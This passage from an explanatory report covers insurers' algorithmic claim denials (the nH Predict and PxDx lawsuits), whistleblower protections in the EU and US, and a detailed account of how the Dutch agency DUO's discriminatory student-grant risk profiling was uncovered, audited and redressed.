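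Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the families sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who really made them, a subject NaviHealth's staff had described to reporters.

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of discovery to the named patients, and the court refused. In March 2026, a magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) set out what the company must disclose.

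| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions | The source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records of staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, back to November 2017 | Discipline records of other NaviHealth staff |
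| Savings that it expected on this care | Its general profits and valuation |
| Its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |

The order goes well beyond what the plaintiffs have obtained from Workday in Derek Mobley's case, where attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias tests. It also covers records from before UnitedHealth adopted the tool in July 2019, so the families can compare practices before and after. The judge noted a Senate investigation's finding that the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but other changes at the company could have contributed.

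Without the data and source code, the families may be able to prove that the forecast replaced doctors' judgement, but they will find it harder to show how accurate the forecast was. The "90% error rate" often cited in coverage of the case does not settle this. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, traces the figure to the complaint. The complaint relies on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and hardly any patients appeal.

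No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. But in September the magistrate judge let the company amend its answer, gave the families another month for their expert evidence, and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Another plaintiff, William Hull, died in February 2026 while the case was pending, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026).

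In the Cigna case, filed in California in July 2023, patients could not tell whether PxDx had handled their claims. Cigna said that "only a small subset of services" go through it, Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In March 2025 a judge let part of the case continue. He dismissed three of the plaintiffs, Courthouse News reported, because Cigna said the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. The insider documents established that the system existed, but only Cigna's own records could show whether it had handled a particular patient's claim.

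By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides asked for more time. The existing timetable already ran into 2027, with arguments over a class action due to finish that February.

### The Palmen memo

Even a clear, correct warning to the right organisation can change nothing. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. Small mistakes could cost a family everything it had received. For example, if childcare cost €11,000 and the state paid €10,000, a family that could prove it had paid only €500 of its own €1,000 share might have to return the full €10,000. Dutch courts accepted this approach until 2019.

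The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help choose which applications to check. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as a factor in that model.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote an internal memo about parents whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. She called its conduct "reprehensible" and recommended compensation. The authority ignored the memo. It became public only in October 2020, after journalists had begun to uncover the affair and shortly before Parliament questioned witnesses, including Palmen.

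During those three and a half years the families remained in debt, often for tens of thousands of euros, and the authority kept pursuing many of them. Some lost their homes or their jobs. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but a committee estimated in January 2025 that compensating everyone would take another 15 to 20 years with the approach then in use. Palmen has been the minister in charge of speeding up compensation since December 2024.

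Her memo was about how officials had treated parents, so acting on it in 2017 might not have exposed the bias in the risk model. But it would have given some families their money years earlier and might have led somebody to look at the rest. Staff at another Dutch agency also raised concerns about its checks on student grants.

### Whom the law protects

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 tries to prevent reports like Palmen's from disappearing. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have a channel for reports, acknowledge each one within seven days, and normally tell the person within three months what they have done about it. Workers, former workers and contractors can also go straight to a public authority. If an employer punishes someone who has made a report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive gives narrower protection to people who go to the press.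 It covers them, for example, if they have already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time.

The EU whistleblower directive protects people whose reports turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields, which include data protection and consumer protection but not discrimination at work or national benefit rules. A Dutch benefits officer could rely on the directive to report the unlawful use of nationality data. To report harsh repayment demands, she would need Dutch law, which also protects people who report other serious abuses.

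Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. This does little so far for staff who work with benefits, hiring or credit software, because most of the Act's duties for such systems do not begin until December 2027. In November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for confidential and anonymous reports. The channel mainly suits people such as engineers at chatbot companies, and a benefits officer would usually have to approach a national authority instead.

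The United States has no general law protecting staff who speak up, so a worker's protection depends on which rule her employer broke. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, lets staff sue on the government's behalf, keep a share of the money recovered, and claim damages if their employer retaliates. It could apply to a NaviHealth case manager, because the government pays for Medicare Advantage. It would not normally help a Cigna doctor who objected to denials in a private employer's plan. Another federal law protects staff at lenders who report breaches of consumer finance rules. Trade secrets law lets people give confidential documents to an official or a lawyer to report a violation of the law, but not to a journalist.

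American laws written specifically for AI mostly address other dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest AI models. The main danger they can report is a catastrophe, such as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law does not cover a claims handler, who does not work for such a company, and 300,000 small denials would not count as one incident.

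The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who report a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. Its wording seems broad enough to include someone who handles insurance claims, but it is less clear which systems it would cover. The forecasts of nH Predict would probably count as AI, but PxDx only checks a claim against a list, so staff who report problems with it might have to argue over whether it is AI. A law that protected reports about any automated decision system would avoid that problem.

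### What staff cannot tell

People who work with a system usually see only one step of it. NaviHealth's case managers said they did not always know what happened to patients after payment stopped. Those who described the secret restrictions on rehabilitation requests believed doctors refused most of those requests, but did not know the rates. NaviHealth told STAT it did not know its denial rates either.

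Staff are even less likely to notice unequal treatment. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received for bulk denial did not include the patient's race or sex, so a medical director could reject 121,000 claims without learning whether one group fared worse. At NaviHealth, the suspicion of bias came from an outside expert on algorithmic bias, Ziad Obermeyer. He pointed out that people sometimes leave a nursing home because they cannot afford to stay, so forecasts based on past stays may be shorter for poorer patients. Testing this would require NaviHealth's database and patients' later health records, which the case managers did not have.

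Speaking up is also risky, which affects who does it. Most of the former employees in both investigations asked for anonymity, often because they feared for their careers or had signed confidentiality agreements. People who have already lost their jobs risk less, but the company can present them as bitter. Readers cannot judge the motives of an anonymous source.

Documents make up for much of this, though staff often have to explain them. The column of figures in Cigna's spreadsheet was headed only "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors said the numbers were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. At NaviHealth, the written targets supported Lynch's account of what her managers had demanded, and she could describe how they applied the targets to patients.

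Some kinds of work also have fewer and fewer insiders. NaviHealth needed case managers to visit nursing homes and talk to families, so many people could see that the forecasts did not fit the patients. When a program rejects job applications or sets insurance prices without a clerk reviewing each case, the only witnesses may be the few people who built it, and they never meet the applicants.

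## One case from start to finish: student-grant checks in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference has been roughly €2,000 a year, so a student who still lives at home can gain by registering at a friend's or an aunt's address. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, scored more than 350,000 students with a points rule to help choose whose address to check. In 2024 the government admitted that the checks had indirectly discriminated against some groups, including students with a migration background. Complaints, staff warnings, journalism and official statistics each exposed part of the problem over more than a decade.

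### How the rule worked

The rule came from a government workshop in March 2010, after a newspaper reported that students were abusing the grant. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a 2024 briefing on the case, officials chose the risk factors from experience and what they saw as common sense. Reviewers later found no document justifying these factors.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scoring table. DUO gave each student between 5 and 120 points for the combination of age and distance from the parents' address, with more points for younger students and shorter distances. In some cases it added up to 30 points when its own record of a student's age differed from the municipal register. It then multiplied the total by a factor for type of education, which ranged from 1.2 for the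 two lowest levels of vocational education to 0.8 for university. The final score ran from 0 to 180. A score of 60 or more meant high risk, and 80 or more meant very high risk.

| Student | Points for age and distance | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, 800 metres from parents | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 80 |
| Aged 21, 7 km from parents | 55 | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
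| Aged 22, 100 km from parents | 15 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

A 21-year-old who lived 7 km from her parents was therefore rated high risk if she was training as a dental assistant and medium risk if she was studying law.

DUO employees then chose whom to visit from the list, concentrating on the three highest risk categories. They looked for students who lived with relatives or in crowded homes, and left out couples, students living alone and those in student housing. A contractor visited the address unannounced and could question the neighbours if nobody opened the door. Until the law changed in December 2011, DUO had to prove that a student lived with her parents. After that, it only had to make it plausible that she did not live where she had registered. It could then reclaim the extra grant and add a fine of up to half that amount, or up to the full amount for a repeat offence.

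### What a checked student could see

Mohammed Elazizi moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He was studying, doing a full-time internship and driving a taxi, so he was out all four times the inspectors visited. Three neighbours told the inspectors they had never seen "a student" there. DUO reclaimed €1,269.60 and fined him €634.80. He challenged both in court. The judges cancelled the fine, which required stronger evidence, but let DUO reclaim the money.

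He could dispute only where he lived. He was not told why DUO had picked his address and not a classmate's, although living with a relative was one of the things its employees looked for. The leaflet that inspectors handed out referred students to a privacy statement, which did not mention profiling. Most of the ten lawyers Amnesty International interviewed did not know about the risk profile when they represented students. From 2022 DUO used a standard text that mentioned the profile and listed several factors, but it left out type of education, so a vocational student who read it could not learn that her course had given her a score 50% higher than that of a university student of the same age, at the same distance from home.

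DUO accused almost 10,000 students. More than 6,000 objected, and one in five of those succeeded. Almost 1,500 went to court, where about a quarter won. But each objection was about one address, so even thousands of them did not reveal how DUO chose which addresses to visit. About 12,000 other students had a visit but no penalty, so they had nothing to appeal.

### Warnings inside and outside the agency

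The consulting firm PwC, which later reviewed the checks for the education minister, found four clear warnings between 2010 and June 2023 that DUO had not handled carefully enough. The warnings were about bias or about vocational students whose surnames did not sound Dutch. DUO's own employees were among those who raised concerns.

Officials at the education ministry considered whether DUO's checks discriminated in 2017, when the childcare benefits affair prompted questions about race in risk models. They concluded that there could be no discrimination because DUO's criteria were objective and did not include race. They reached a similar conclusion in 2021, after a request from parliament. Both times they checked which criteria the rule used but not whom it selected, so they could not have found a criterion that acted as a proxy for race.

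In 2020 DUO accidentally sent one email to a student and 28 others with all the addresses visible. The student noticed that only a few had Dutch surnames, and told a lawyer. Even a list this short can be strong evidence. If, for example, four of the 28 had Dutch surnames and half of all students with the grant did, a random selection would include so few Dutch surnames only about once in 11,000 tries. The lawyer raised possible bias with DUO, which he says reacted indignantly. He then raised it in court, but the judges did not investigate the profile.

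Two lawyers, Rudolf van der Ham and Diane Pietersz, voiced suspicions in 2020 and 2021, according to Hofland's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*. In 2021 a student of Turkish descent who was living with an aunt also complained formally. Inspectors had allegedly told the aunt that they often caught people of her background cheating. In June 2023 DUO said it had never received such signals, but PwC's findings show that it had. The spokesperson may have believed the denial, since a remark about bias in a dispute over one student's address can easily stay in that student's file.

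### Courts that accepted the profile

DUO told district courts about the profile in at least 11 cases between 2013 and 2023. In three of them, the judges briefly assessed some of the criteria, relying on a 2011 government memorandum that did not give all the criteria or their weights. In one case, DUO explained that it counted type of education because vocational students more often live with their parents, and the court found this "not unreasonable".

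A group's tendency to live at home can be evidence that its members are more likely to cheat, although Amnesty International objects that it is no indication of this. If 800 of 1,000 vocational students and 200 of 1,000 university students live at home, and 2% of those at home falsely register elsewhere, then 16 of the 216 vocational students registered as living away would be cheating (7.4%), compared with 4 of the 804 university students (0.5%). DUO's reasoning was plausible, but it was a guess, and the judges do not appear to have asked whether anyone had tested it.

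The highest court for disputes over student grants learned of the profile at least three times in 2014 and 2015 and did not ask how it worked. In 2022 a lawyer told a district court that nobody could verify the criteria, and compared the case to the childcare benefits affair. The court ruled that DUO had used objective factors, and it found no bias. According to Amnesty International, no court appears to have examined the selection for discrimination until October 2024.

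### 376 clients

In June 2023 several Dutch newsrooms, including the investigative platform Investico, the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper Trouw, published findings from 32 lawyers who had represented 376 students against DUO over about ten years. By the lawyers' count, 367 of the students (97.6%) had a migration background.

People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of the people DUO penalised, but differences in readiness to hire a lawyer could hardly explain a figure this high. If half of the penalised students had a migration background, those students would have to be about 41 times as likely as the others to go to one of these lawyers to produce this figure. The rule, the employees who chose whom to visit, the inspectors and the officials who judged their reports could all have contributed to the imbalance, and the figure could not show which of them did.

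According to Erasmus Magazine's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*, DUO first replied that origin played no part because the algorithm did not contain it, and would describe the algorithm only in general terms. Joost Eerdmans, the leader of a right-wing party, pointed out that three-quarters of the students had lost in court. Some of them had probably cheated, but a discriminatory selection will also catch some cheats, so the court losses don't show whether DUO chose fairly whom to check.

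The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped use of the rule and ordered DUO to choose students at random. He also commissioned the PwC review.

### What the review and the random samples added

PwC could see DUO's procedures, which the reporters could not, but it did not know any student's background, so it used the make-up of each student's neighbourhood instead. Students in areas where many residents had a migration background had probably received more checks than the risk profile would explain. The minister concluded in March 2024 that DUO had indirectly discriminated.

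DUO already had some better evidence from random samples of students it had checked in 2014 and 2017. In 2024 Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO had hired, used these samples to test the rule. The minister summarised the results in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). Age and type of education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. Most of those students lost the grant after the law changed in 2015, and DUO eventually checked only vocational students, for whom the samples supported none of the three factors.

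The best argument for the rule is its apparent accuracy. DUO found abuse in 38.9% of the cases it selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% of a random sample that year. The ministry concluded that selecting by risk was about ten times as effective as checking at random. But these figures measure the whole process, including the employees' choices, and a finding of abuse meant only that DUO considered it plausible. It is harder to show that a student really lives in a relative's spare room than in a student house, so selecting relatives' homes could increase findings of abuse without catching more cheats.

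Checks made after June 2023 also cast doubt on the older findings. DUO now let students send evidence after a visit and had to take it into account, and it withdrew the grant in only 0.54% of its random checks. If abuse was still as common as in 2014, about 85% of the findings in the 2014 random sample were mistakes. But abuse may also have fallen, and nobody has established how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

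### Totals from the national statistics office

Until the spring of 2024, all the evidence about students' origins was indirect. The student with the email had relied on surnames, the lawyers on what they knew of their clients, and PwC on neighbourhoods. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that hard figures then came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which holds data on where people and their parents were born.

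DUO asked for totals on students who had received the grant in 2014, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022. The office broke them down by the facts the rule used, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. The auditors could therefore compare groups without learning any individual's background. A student counted as having a non-European background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

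In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 22% of grant recipients and 36% of those the rule rated high or very high risk. They were about twice as likely as other recipients to get one of these ratings, because their share of the ratings was 36 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.64 times their share of recipients, while the ratio for everyone else was 64 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.82.

Type of education was one reason. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of grant recipients in the two lowest vocational levels and 13.2% of those at university. They also tended to live closer to their parents. They were older on average, which lowered their scores because the rule gave younger students more points, but not by enough to offset the other two factors.

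The employees' choices added more to the disparity than the rule did. Employees selected students with a non-European background for a visit 6.2 times as often as students with a Dutch background. Part of this difference came from the scores, but there was also a difference within the same risk category. Students with a non-European background were selected 5.5 times as often among those rated high risk in 2014, and 1.8 times as often among those rated low risk. The UK benefits department defends its advances model by pointing out that a person always makes the decision, but at DUO that step added most of the disparity.

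The auditors found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The instructions they followed may explain much of the disparity. Officials skipped student housing, where the current residents often choose new tenants, and Amnesty International cites research showing that students from ethnic minorities have difficulty getting a place there. More of these students live with relatives, which the instructions treated as suspicious.

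A test with invented students would have been little help in finding bias in the rule itself, because two students who differed only in surname would have received the same score. DUO could have tested its employees by giving them matched files with different names, but nobody seems to have tried.

### Looking for groups without knowing anyone's background

Many organisations cannot get official totals. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a method that looks for badly treated groups without any data on origin, and used the official figures only to check its results. Four of the seven authors work for Algorithm Audit. The method, called clustering, sorts people into groups with similar records. They applied it as follows:

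1. They took the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014, the last year in which all types of education qualified. They left out 34,050 whom the rule could not rate, for example because it lacked the parents' address. That left 214,599.
2. They chose a result to compare, which was whether the rule had rated a student high or very high risk.
3. They set aside a fifth of the students for a later test.
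4. A program put all the others in one group and split it into two, each with similar education, age and distance. It then took the group whose members' ratings varied most and tried to split that one, and continued until any further split would have left a group too small.
5. They assigned the students they had set aside to the finished groups and tested whether each group's share of high-risk ratings differed from everyone else's. They needed new students for this because a program that searches for differences will find some by luck. They also set a stricter standard of significance, since they were running several tests.
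6. They used the official totals to estimate the share of each group with a non-European background. The rule's categories allow 160 combinations of education, age and distance, and the office had reported the share for each.

The program found three groups, and the differences between them were far too large to be due to chance.

| Typical students in the group | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
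|---|---|---|---|
| University students, usually living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last group contained 16% of the students and about two-fifths of the high-risk ratings. Data for 2019, when almost all recipients were in vocational education, produced two groups. The rule had rated 46% of the first group high risk, and an estimated 36% of that group had a non-European background. In the second group, the figures were 17% and 14%.

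The groups are only a rough stand-in for origin. Students with a non-European background made up less than half of the worst-affected group, and most of them were in the other two groups. If background made no difference to ratings within each group, the table would imply that the rule rated about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk and 18% of the others. That is a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 2 in the official totals, so the clustering showed the direction of the gap but understated its size.

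The clustering was also tested on an easy case, because it sorted students by the same three facts that the rule used. Anyone with the scoring table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would come out worst. Clustering would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, but someone would still have to realise who the people in each group tend to be. DUO's officials had failed to do that with only three inputs. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, who would still have to judge whether a difference is unlawful.

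The audit compared ratings rather than mistakes because outcomes were available for only 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed, about 1% of the 298,882 students in the two years of data. It also examined only the score, so it could not detect the larger disparity in the employees' choices.

### Apology and repayment

Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government in March 2024. On 29 October, a district court in the province of Overijssel was the first known to examine the discrimination. DUO had visited a student who was young, was in the lowest vocational levels and lived near her parent. The ministry argued that its decision was based on the visit, not the score. The court held that the discriminatory selection made the evidence from the visit unusable, and annulled the decision.

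Two weeks later the minister announced that DUO would reverse every fine and reclaimed grant resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, for about 10,000 students. This would cost €61 million, including €14 million for administration. The minister acknowledged that some of the money would go to people who had cheated. DUO had no other evidence against them and could no longer collect any. On the same day the Dutch data protection authority published its own finding that DUO's use of the data had been discriminatory and unlawful.

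Repayments began in September 2025. In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for damages (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). It will offer €2,000 plus interest to each student DUO penalised and €500 to each of the roughly 12,000 students DUO visited but did not penalise. This will cost a further €80 million, about half of it for administration, and the government expects to finish in 2030.

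DUO will contact these students itself, so they don't have to know they were harmed. But it has no precise record of up to 4,000 others whom it visited during trials of the rule between 2009 and 2012. They will have to come forward themselves, and DUO plans to announce this on its website.

| Evidence | When | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections and court cases | 2012–2023 | Mistakes about individual addresses | How DUO chose whom to check |
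| DUO's notices to students | Until 2023 | That DUO had checked them and, from 2022, some of the factors | Type of education, and how other students fared |
| Warnings from staff, lawyers and students | 2010–2023 | Suspicions of bias, and one email with mostly foreign surnames | The full set of students checked |
| Journalists' count of lawyers' clients | June 2023 | 367 of 376 had a migration background | Students without these lawyers, and the stage at which the imbalance arose |
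| PwC's review | March 2024 | Extra checks in some neighbourhoods, and ignored warnings | Each student's own background |
| Random samples | Taken in 2014 and 2017, analysed in 2024 | Age and education predicted abuse poorly | Whom the rule affected most |
| Official totals | May 2024 | Twice the rate of high-risk ratings and 6.2 times the rate of selection for visits | Why employees chose as they did, and which accusations were wrong |
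| Court ruling | October 2024 | The selection was unjustified, so the evidence was unusable | Whether the student had in fact lived at the address |
| Clustering | 2025 | High-risk ratings for 50% of one group, against 3% and 19% of the others | Employees' choices, and most outcomes |
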